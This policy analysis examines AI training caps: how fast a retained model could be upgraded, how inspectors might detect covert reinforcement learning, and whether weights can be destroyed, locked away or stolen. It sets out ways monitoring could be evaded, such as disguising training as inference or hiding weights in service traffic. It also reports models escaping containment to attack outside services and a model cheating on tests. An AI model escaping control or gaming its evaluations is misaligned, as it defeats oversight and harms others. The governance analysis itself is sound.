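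If research had sped up that much, one might expect the models to improve faster. As of August, according to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* has since reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's combined index, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend. It is too early to tell how much of this is due to AI doing research.

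### Feedback and the need for experiments

Progress could accelerate sharply if each improvement made the next one faster to achieve. This depends on whether each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose the first doubling of training efficiency takes six months. If every doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next takes 1.25 times as much work, the first four take 6, 5, 4.2 and 3.5 months. If the two numbers are swapped, the doublings take 6, 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

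Existing models of AI development, including Gan's and the AI Futures Project's, mostly assume the first pattern. But IFP thinks fully automated research might only maintain the current rate of progress. Data could run short, or gains in subjects where a computer can check the answers might not carry over to messier work.

Another good reason to doubt that a retained model could escape a cap this way is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Without chips, even a million AI researchers couldn't test their ideas. If half of a project's time goes into waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking can only double its pace.

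The draft treaty allows 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If these chips ran at a tenth of their top speed and each copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 wrote 50 tokens a second, they could run about 430 copies at once. If the owner instead used the chips for training experiments, at the speed the draft assumes, they could complete about 100 experiments a week of 1e20 FLOP each, enough to train only a small language model with less than a billion weights. The chips can't do both at full capacity, so 430 copies working as researchers would have to share very few experiments.

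A method that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one. The owner would eventually have to test it in a large training run, which a cap forbids. Gan's equations also imply that a project with a hundredth of the chips works at a tenth of the pace. Even a tenfold gain in productivity, the top of Gan's scale, would then only restore its original pace.

The argument is strongest for pretraining and weaker for fine-tuning and scaffolding, the upgrades that matter most here. A team can test a new fine-tuning method directly on the retained model it wants to improve, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning of a 32-billion-weight model took only about 2.5e21 FLOP. Scaffolding experiments need no training. AI researchers under a cap would therefore probably make faster progress upgrading existing models than building new ones.

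A state could also split the work between a declared data centre and a small hidden cluster. It could run thousands of copies of a model in the data centre, where inference is legal, to generate ideas, and send only the most promising ones to the cluster. Inspectors who checked the data centre for training would find none. To detect the work, they would have to know what the state was using the models for.

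### Whether existing models are still safe to keep

Everything so far assumes that a retained model must become more capable before it is dangerous. MIRI judged in 2025 that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and much of the case for keeping them depends on that judgment. If a model already has a dangerous ability, its owner doesn't need to upgrade it, and the breakout time is zero.

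MIRI's judgement about cybersecurity was reasonable at the time. Wallace and colleagues found in August 2025 that no model they tested, including o3, could complete even their simple cyber ranges without hints. Biology was already less clear, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in July 2025.

By December 2026, however, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical". According to Constantin, AISI said its results support placing both Astra models in that category. OpenAI defines a "Critical" model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

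Incidents have also occurred outside planned tests. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their isolated environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and AISI have since reported similar but less serious cases. Such models were already hard to contain, and upgrading them further would make it harder.

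Someone could still defend the premise. Breaking into an undefended test network is far less serious than a catastrophe, and companies have used the same abilities to find and repair flaws. If a cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, a skilled hacking program may not be dangerous in the sense MIRI meant. The models also can't yet replace the best human AI researchers, whom a secret project would need most.

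On balance, though, the 2025 premise no longer holds for the strongest closed models if large cyberattacks count among the harms a cap should prevent. The same models may be close to the threshold in AI research, and too little is known about what people could do with them in biology to tell. A government that takes "Critical" at face value has to consider whether these models now meet Scher and colleagues' condition for controlling inference as well as training.

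The same conclusion does not apply to every retained model. Older open-weight models such as gpt-oss look no more dangerous than they did in 2025, but more recent ones are closer to the frontier. The Decoder reports that AISI found open-weight models about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones, and that a long run with one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost only $1.19. Governments would have to assess each model separately, and those assessments would have to be good enough to rely on for years.

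### What tests before a cap can miss

A test shows only what a model did with the token limit and software the testers gave it. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and that some hacking successes appeared only at much higher limits. According to The Decoder, newer models gain the most from higher limits, so a test with a fixed limit understates their abilities more than those of older models.

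Thorough testing is also becoming expensive, because the number of tokens a model needs for a task increases with the time a human expert would take. Suppose an eight-hour task needs 50 million tokens and costs $10. If token use rises in proportion to the expert's time, a month-long task (160 working hours) needs a billion tokens and costs $200. Ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $200,000 for one model with one kind of scaffolding. The same weights can score very differently with different scaffolding, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

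Cheating by models can make test results hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Testers may overestimate a model's ability if they count cheating as success, and underestimate it if they count cheating as failure, because the model might have been able to solve the problem honestly.

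Even expert testers have trouble predicting how long a test will remain useful. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to go unbeaten for much longer. The models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. If a model completes a range on every run, the range can't show how far the model's abilities exceed what the test requires, or how much an upgrade would add.

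Using more compute at inference does not improve every ability. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common of many answers did not improve gpt-oss's results in biology, and AISI cites METR results suggesting that some software tasks stop benefiting from more tokens. Where scores have leveled off across several compute budgets and kinds of scaffolding, inspectors can be more confident that they have seen most of what the existing weights can do with current methods.

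Inspectors could better estimate a retained model's potential by repeating OpenAI's worst-case exercise on it. They would train a copy for each dangerous ability, give each copy large budgets and the best available software, and test the copies instead of the original. This would be far more informative than an ordinary evaluation, but it would create the models they were worried about, so they would need to guard them closely or be able to destroy them reliably.

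Such an exercise would also use only the methods that existed at the time. A model that passed could become dangerous if someone discovered better fine-tuning or scaffolding methods during the cap. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk, so he advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. For retained models, that means leaving a margin between the best result inspectors can obtain and the level they consider dangerous, and repeating the tests whenever methods improve.

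## How long an upgrade would take and whether others would notice

A margin between what a retained model can do and what would be dangerous helps other countries only if they can act before the owner crosses it. That depends on how long the upgrade would take and how soon they would notice. How long a training run takes is predictable from its size and the number of chips, but an upgrade also requires slower work that a FLOP count leaves out.

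### The formula

An upgrade goes through preparation, training, and then testing and deployment. The breakout time T is the sum:

T = P + C ÷ (N × R × U) + D

P is the preparation time, and D is the time for testing and deployment. C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and R is the number of operations each chip can perform per second. U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Dividing the middle term by 86,400 converts it from seconds to days.

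Scher and colleagues set R at 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 at 16-bit precision. MIRI calculates that 16 of these chips would take 730 days to perform 1e24 operations, which implies 100% utilisation. Real 16-bit runs achieve much lower utilisation, but chips running at half their maximum 8-bit speed would also take 730 days.

The table's first column uses this full rate. The next assumes 40% of it, in line with the 38% to 43% that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites for Meta's Llama 3.1. The last assumes 10%, a rough allowance for reinforcement learning.

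| Training run (FLOP) | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Full rate | 40% utilisation | 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 16 | 73 days | 183 days | 2 years |
| 1e23 | 1,000 | 28 hours | 3 days | 12 days |
| 1e25 | 1,000 | 117 days | 293 days | 3.2 years |
| 1e25 | 10,000 | 12 days | 29 days | 117 days |
| 1e26 | 100,000 | 12 days | 29 days | 117 days |

The first two rows show the largest run the draft treaty would allow on a retained model. That run would take between ten weeks and two years on the biggest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, and at most 12 days on 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million, which most governments and many companies could afford.

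Training a new frontier model takes much longer than upgrading an existing one. With 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, a pretraining run of 1e26 FLOP would take 293 days. Even at 10% utilisation, the same chips could give a model the owner had kept 1e24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in 12 days. The owner would therefore have a result about 25 times sooner, though 1e24 FLOP may not be enough to make the model dangerous.

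### Why reinforcement learning runs slowly

Reinforcement learning has low utilisation because the model spends most of the time writing answers, one token at a time. The chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. In pretraining the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

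*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that software that handled many requests together raised utilisation on a single H100 from about 0.1% to 10% for one model. The models tested were small and produced audio, so the figure is only a rough guide to large language models.

Answers also vary in length. In the simplest arrangement, the weights can't change until the longest answer in a batch is finished, so chips that finish early sit idle. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which generating answers took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. The paper's own tests used shorter answers and gave 49% and 58%.

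If generation takes 85% of the time at 5% utilisation and the rest of the step runs at 30%, overall utilisation is about 9%. The lower estimate of the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 implies about 4%.

Better software can shorten these times. Many developers now let some chips keep generating while others train, though the model then learns partly from answers by a slightly older version of itself. A survey by Gholipour and colleagues lists one such system that made each step 10.7 times faster for a model with 405 billion weights. But faster steps don't guarantee faster learning. Of the 80 methods the survey compares, only 12 are reported to both make generation more efficient and reduce how much of it is needed. If utilisation rose from 10% to 40% during a pause, training would take a quarter of the time with no extra chips.

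### A recent example

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full timings for training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights that uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection pretrained Beam in 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, equal to about 14,000 H100s. The main reinforcement-learning campaign then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, equal to about 24,000 H100s.

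The campaign therefore used more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, the stages after the base model used only about 5% as much chip time as the base model. Having Beam's base model would have saved someone less than a third of the chip time for the two stages together, while having the finished model would have saved all of it. This is a reason to worry more about finished models than base models, and the strongest retained models are all finished.

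The campaign looks much smaller when counted in FLOP. Pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks in the campaign. If these averaged between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, and each token took ten operations per active weight, they used between 2.3e23 and 1.2e24 FLOP. That is more than the draft treaty allows, but only 0.4% to 2% of what the chips could have done at full speed. On these assumptions, even the times in the table's 10% column are too short for a model that learns by using tools and has to wait for them to respond.

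Reflection also reports that Beam's scores kept improving throughout the campaign, "with no sign of a plateau". An owner with more time could presumably have raised them further.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Failures interrupt large training runs. Beam's pretraining recovered from failures 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the slow return to full speed. Of the elapsed time, 77% was spent on steps that contributed to the finished model. Utilisation during those steps averaged 18%, so over the whole period the chips achieved about 14% of their maximum, roughly a third of the 40% in the table.

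Published figures often leave out failed runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning behind its released model, but this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and side experiments. A violator would have to allow time for all of these. If ten 12-day runs failed before one succeeded, training would take more than four months.

Some faults spoil a training run without stopping it. The software that generates answers and the software that adjusts the weights can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights, and this distorts what the model learns. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement-learning failures, warns that a change meant only to speed up generation can also alter what the model produces. Experienced engineers know to check for such faults, but a less experienced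 team could lose weeks before noticing them. Skilled staff therefore shorten a breakout, just as extra chips do.

The owner also needs tasks and a way to score them. Reflection prepared tasks in seven areas, from software engineering to professional office work. It ran them in isolated environments on more than 20 computer clusters in four regions. For some tasks, a second AI model reviewed the attempts that had passed automatic checks. Few of these tasks would help a violator who wanted a different ability, but a strong retained model could write many of the new tasks needed.

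Preparation can easily take longer than training. If preparation takes six months, testing takes one, and the upgrade needs 1e24 FLOP at 10% utilisation, the breakout takes 7.4 months with 10,000 chips and 10.8 months with 1,000. Removing 90% of the chips therefore lengthens the breakout by less than half. For a 1e26 FLOP pretraining run at 40% utilisation, with the same preparation and testing, the same cut would raise the total from about 17 months to more than eight years. Limits on chips therefore delay new models much more than they delay upgrades.

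Both upgrade totals are well short of the two-to-three-year target in the September essay on destroying weights. Other countries could get even less warning, because writing the tasks and scoring programs takes few AI chips and looks like ordinary software development from outside. In the example with 10,000 chips, if others first noticed when training began, 1.4 of the 7.4 months would remain.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like permitted use

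Under the draft treaty, monitors first determine whether AI chips are running existing models or training new ones. Pretraining is relatively easy to recognise because thousands of chips repeat the same cycle for weeks while exchanging large amounts of data.

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be running a model rather than training it. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate answers for every chip it used for training, so 80% to 84% of its chips were doing inference. According to Gholipour and colleagues, developers often generate these answers with the same software that serves ordinary customers, such as vLLM and SGLang.

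Of the ten operations per weight assumed above for each token, two generate the token and six train on it. An inspector who identified only the training chips would therefore find about a fifth of the hardware but more than half of the FLOP. Training's share of the FLOP would be smaller if the developer discarded many attempts before training.

An inspector with access to the software could still look for differences between reinforcement learning and a commercial service. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the training program has a batch of tasks ready at once, while customers send requests when they like. Training also repeats the same tasks in later rounds. The chips that generate the tokens also have to supply each token's probability, because the training program uses it.

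Frequently changing weights are probably the most useful sign of an upgrade for inspectors. A commercial service can run one version of a model for months, whereas Beam's generating chips repeatedly loaded new weights, taking about 12 seconds each time. If inspectors kept a hash of every approved model, as annawang proposes for new versions, chips that kept loading unapproved weights would stand out. Inspectors would need to see what the chips load, which is more intrusive than measuring how much electricity they use.

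### What monitoring can detect

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) groups the proposed checks by purpose. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch chips in use, and audits later check what the operator declared. Other measures limit what a chip can do or require approval before a job runs. All of them work best when the chips are already gathered in known facilities.

Two recent studies show that inspectors could tell training from other work without reading anyone's data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, to make this distinction with 98.2% accuracy across nine kinds of chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cable of one H200. Five-second recordings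 were enough to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models new to the software. The moment when the weights changed was especially easy to recognise.

These results are encouraging for pretraining and fine-tuning, but neither study's training jobs include reinforcement learning. In a reinforcement learning run, the same methods would probably recognise the chips that adjust the weights as training, but would probably classify the chips that generate outputs as doing inference. That classification would be correct but would understate the size of the project.

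False alarms are manageable. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted work, which would be about 3,000 chips at each check in a data centre with 100,000. A real training project should be easier to identify over time, because the same group of chips would be flagged repeatedly.

Auditors could also rerun part of an operator's declared job and compare the results. This is harder for reinforcement learning than for pretraining because the model's answers are partly random and different software can calculate slightly different probabilities, so auditors would have to accept approximate matches. Even a perfect match would confirm only that the declared job took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the harder problem of showing that a cluster ran nothing else.

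*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automatic classifiers to scan users' prompts and models' replies. Reinforcement learning would be fairly conspicuous in those records because it involves thousands of attempts at the same problems. But the check works only on monitored chips, and inference needs so few chips that nearly all the relevant clusters would have to be monitored.

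Barnett expects states to demand full access to every job if they stop trusting these methods. The last resort is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would end covert reinforcement learning on those chips, but also the permitted use that a training cap is meant to preserve.

### Limits on memory and small clusters

The draft treaty originally defined a monitored cluster by its computing speed. MIRI later realised that this left too much room for training spread over many small sites, so it added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

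A memory limit also affects upgrades, because training a model takes much more memory than running it. At one byte per weight, a model of Beam's size needs about 500 gigabytes to run. Training all of its weights in the usual way takes at least 7,000 gigabytes, because the chips must also hold more precise copies of the weights and a record of recent adjustments. A cluster just under the limit could run such a model but could not train it by the standard method. The limit does much less to restrain smaller models, since one with 32 billion weights needs about 450 gigabytes for the same kind of training.

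MIRI concedes that clusters of around 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It hopes that a run lasting two years would be discovered anyway. That is plausible for a run of 1e24 FLOP, but a smaller upgrade would finish sooner and leave less time for a leak.

### Reinforcement learning across distant machines

Developers have commercial reasons to spread reinforcement learning over several sites. A site that generates answers needs only a current copy of the weights, and it sends back text, scores and probabilities. Unlike in pretraining, it doesn't have to exchange data with chips at other sites at every step.

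Gholipour and colleagues survey systems that use spare capacity, combine different kinds of chip or borrow idle chips from commercial services. One that uses spare capacity did 1.5 to 2 times as much work as before. Another transferred new weights between clusters nearly 20 times faster than before, in tests with 8 to 16 chips. These systems are meant to save money, and their results don't show that anyone could run a large project unnoticed.

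They do weaken one of the assumptions behind a training cap. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on slow connections to stop chips from training together, but slow connections hinder pretraining far more than they hinder generating answers. But the chips that adjust the weights still have to work closely together. In Beam's case there were roughly 1,600 to 2,100 of these chips, equivalent to at least 3,700 H100s and far above the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. Inspectors looking for reinforcement learning would do best to concentrate on these chips.

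People and purchases could also provide evidence of an upgrade. MIRI points out that a network large enough to train a frontier model in secret would need tens of thousands of small sites, and that any of the technicians visiting them might report it. Governments would also be tracking chips and could inspect suspicious buildings. These arguments are strong for frontier pretraining but weaker for an upgrade that needs 1,000 chips and a small team.

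### Breakout time and the response window

In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the response window is the time a follower that secretly resumes would need to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, restarting takes no time, and the window at the start of the pause is 12 months.

The window shrinks because both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme that starts later begins with the same model but advances faster. After two years of the chip growth Gan assumes, research runs four times as fast, but the window shrinks by only about half. This is because the follower at first makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and extra chips don't speed that up.

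A shorter window requires closer monitoring. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. A country caught within the window ends up in the open race, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan measures it by the average number of detections per month it would produce if someone were cheating, and sets the cost at 27 per unit. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 per month. At that rate, the chance of detection takes 6.89 months to reach 32%. This is the critical window. With a shorter window, reaching 32% would require monitoring that costs more than the agreement is worth.

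| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold. If the leader took two months to restart, this limit would come at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would move the limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

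The inputs are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the dates depend on the numbers chosen. The result that more chips shorten the window is much more reliable than the figure of 18.9 months.

Deterrence is also a weak standard when one breakout could be catastrophic. A 32% chance of detection is enough to discourage a government that weighs costs and benefits as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

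### What a shorter upgrade path would change

Gan's model doesn't represent post-training separately. A single measure of capability rises as each country does research, and a country can't raise it faster by training a finished AI model further. If countries can do this in reality, the real window is shorter than the one in Gan's model from the first day of the pause. The agreement would then need more monitoring at every date, and it would fail sooner or never begin.

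Gan's variants with a faster follower suggest the size of the effect, although they change how the follower does research, not how it upgrades a model. If the follower needs 9.1 months to catch up instead of 12, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 8. If it needs 6 months, no agreement can hold, even at the start.

The leader may be the bigger problem, because it has the strongest models to upgrade. Gan assumes, without calculating it, that a breakout by the leader would take 12 months. If the leader could gain a decisive advantage in less than 6.89 months by upgrading an existing model, the agreement would fail at the baseline cost of monitoring, however slow the follower was.

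Suppose an upgrade took four months from start to finish. The monitoring that Gan finds sufficient at the start of the pause would detect it about 12% of the time, below the 32% needed for deterrence. Halving the cost of monitoring would cut the critical window to 3.45 months, just short enough for an agreement to hold. But halving the cost would not be enough if others could detect the upgrade only during its last 1.4 months, as in the earlier example with 10,000 chips. They would have to learn of it during the preparation, perhaps from a whistleblower.

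## Whether weights can be destroyed, locked or guarded

If others would see only the last few weeks of an upgrade, governments might prefer to act before it starts. They could order the model's owner to destroy the weights, lock them away, or keep them only where inspectors can watch. How much this would achieve depends on whether the owner could secretly keep a copy and on how good everyone else's existing models are.

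### Why nobody can verify a deletion

Erasing a file is easy. Convincing a rival that no other copy exists is much harder, and Barnett calls it "an unsolved problem".

Ordinary training produces many copies of a model's weights. Developers load the weights onto many chips at once and save checkpoints throughout the run in case something fails. Once the model is in service, every data centre that runs it needs a copy too. Each copy is small. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits per weight, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

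A treaty could require tamper-proof logs from the first day of training. Barnett doubts that even this would be enough, because someone might reconstruct the weights from side channels, which are traces that a chip gives off while it works, such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer, who has the chips, than for an outside spy. The logs would also start too late for models that already exist.

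An order to delete weights would still have some effect. A company that hid a copy would risk prosecution and would depend on the silence of every engineer who knew about it. A government that hid a copy would need the same silence but would not risk prosecution. Deletion is therefore more believable when a government requires it of its companies than when rival governments promise it to each other.

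### Proving that a memory is empty

Computer scientists have a partial answer in the "proof of secure erasure", an exchange that gives an inspector evidence that a device has just erased its memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) studies these proofs.

In the earliest version, from 2010, the inspector sends the device enough random numbers to fill its whole memory. The device must then calculate a short code from all of them, using the last few as the key. It can't start until the key arrives, so it has to store the earlier numbers, which overwrites the old contents. The inspector does the same calculation and compares the codes.

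In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tried seven methods of this kind on three cheap controllers with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. The methods worked, though slow devices could take several seconds, and none was best in every setting. A terabyte is more than two million times the size of the largest memory they tested.

Some methods also guarantee that only part of the memory is erased. One guarantees this for only 1/32 of the memory, while newer methods did so for 90% in an example with 8 kilobytes. If a proof of erasure covered 90% of the memory in a group of servers with 10 terabytes, the remaining terabyte could hold a frontier model.

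Bursuc and colleagues explain that a cheat can also defeat the simple methods by having another machine calculate the device's answer. Most earlier work assumed that the inspector had cut the device off from the outside world. The newer methods time the replies instead. A signal takes a microsecond to travel 300 metres, so an answer from a distant machine would arrive late.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, an account of engineering work on AI servers, explains that inspectors must wipe the whole system at once, or the owner could move data between disks ahead of them. Some memory can't be wiped at all because it holds software and keys that the machine needs.

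A successful erasure proof shows that one machine held almost no other data at one moment. It can't rule out a copy on another machine. The methods that Gil-Pons and colleagues tested also aren't designed to stop a laboratory from recovering traces of the old data from the hardware, and physical destruction is more reliable for that purpose. Erasure proofs would be useful for checking that chips leaving a guarded site carried no weights, but this wouldn't show that every copy of a model was gone.

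### How small a stolen copy can be

Compression makes a copy of a model's weights easier to smuggle out. Developers commonly shrink weights two- to fourfold to make a model cheaper to run. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress them much further, because the thief can accept a damaged file and repair the model later by retraining it.

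Researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training text. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. A model with random weights given the same retraining did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

Brown and colleagues also model a theft over a network, where the thief hides the weights in a service's normal replies. The theft takes T days, where T is the size of the compressed file divided by the amount of data the thief can hide each day. If the defender has a probability p of noticing each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. For example, if the uncompressed file takes 160 days to steal and p is 1%, the thief succeeds 20% of the time. Compressing the file sixteenfold cuts the theft to 10 days and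 raises the chance of success to 90%.

At 1.15 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fit into 0.4 terabytes. Repairing a model like DeepSeek-V3 with the same share of the original text would mean training on about 2 billion tokens. That would take about 4.7e20 FLOP, a twentieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires approval.

Most of the evidence comes from small models. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model of 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the restored weights match the originals, not on how well the restored model works. Their preferred defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. If every authorised site had its own pattern, investigators could trace a leaked file to its source, but they couldn't undo the leak.

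### The open-weight floor

Deleting weights cannot reduce the available AI capability below that of the best open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes publication as irreversible, because people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The leading model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

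Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its broad index between January and May 2026, but the real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. The secret tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train a model towards questions they have never seen.

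Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking as of October. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Their comparison predates Moonshot's release of the K3.1 Pro weights. AISI tested the previous version of Z.ai's model, GLM-5.2, and found it four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

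| Yardstick | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index, 3 December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Broad index, average for early 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Mantell and Stewart |

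Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company's private model is two months ahead of its public one, deleting both would set the company back five months instead of three.

### What deletion would gain

If governments managed to delete every closed model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a violator would need about three more months to reach any given capability level, at the recent pace of progress. That would lengthen the September essay's breakout time from one to two years to 15 to 27 months. Deletion alone would achieve the essay's two-year minimum only if the breakout time was already at least 21 months.

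The gain from deletion could matter more in hacking. The breakout time is zero for the abilities that the two Astra models already have. If the October gap is a fair guide, deletion would raise it to six or seven months.

These months assume the speed of the leading companies, with all their chips. By Gan's equations, three months of progress would take 30 months with a hundredth of the chips. A small delay from deleting weights can therefore become a large one if governments also keep chips from a violator.

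On the other hand, the violator might catch up faster than the leaders first advanced, because the methods already exist and experienced staff remember them. Its prospects depend largely on where the closed models' lead comes from. If the lead comes from better base models, the violator would have to repeat a large pretraining run, which a working cap would prevent. If it comes from post-training, the violator could start from an open model and might need only weeks of computation once the tasks were ready.

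Kimi K3.1 Pro weakens the case for deletion. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that it has the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. If that was at the end of July, as Moonshot had announced, K3 matched the closed models of late April, while K3.1 Pro matched one from 1 September. On those dates, further training of a single base model covered about four months of the frontier's progress in a little over three months. A violator with similar resources might make up the whole three-month gap just as quickly.

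### Reasons to keep the weights

Deletion would probably push many businesses and public services from closed models to open ones, which could make misuse harder to catch. The provider of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. AISI points out that these options aren't available when an open model runs on someone else's machine.

Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on model transparency, requires the weights. After a deletion, researchers could still study open models, but not the systems whose behaviour worried people enough to destroy them.

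Defenders benefit from the gap too. AISI describes it as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Under a cap that stopped open models from improving, this advantage might last for years, and deleting the closed models would end it. An open model can also be good enough for some defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

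Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, which it says is cheap and avoids irreversibly closing off options. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* described the commitment as a step beyond anything its author had seen at other AI laboratories. A treaty could override such a promise. The promise also means that a company keeps models the public can no longer use, so inspectors would need an inventory of retired and internal models as well as those on sale.

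### Keeping weights under guard

Research and Anthropic's promise require that the weights survive, but not that the owner can use them freely. Governments could choose among several arrangements short of destruction, but all of them would cover only the copies that the owner declares.

The least disruptive option is to allow the weights only in monitored data centres. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research organisation RAND, proposes buildings with strictly separated systems, one-way data links and software that operators can't freely change. RAND thinks builders could start with proven technology. Limited connections and fixed software make the design unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects.

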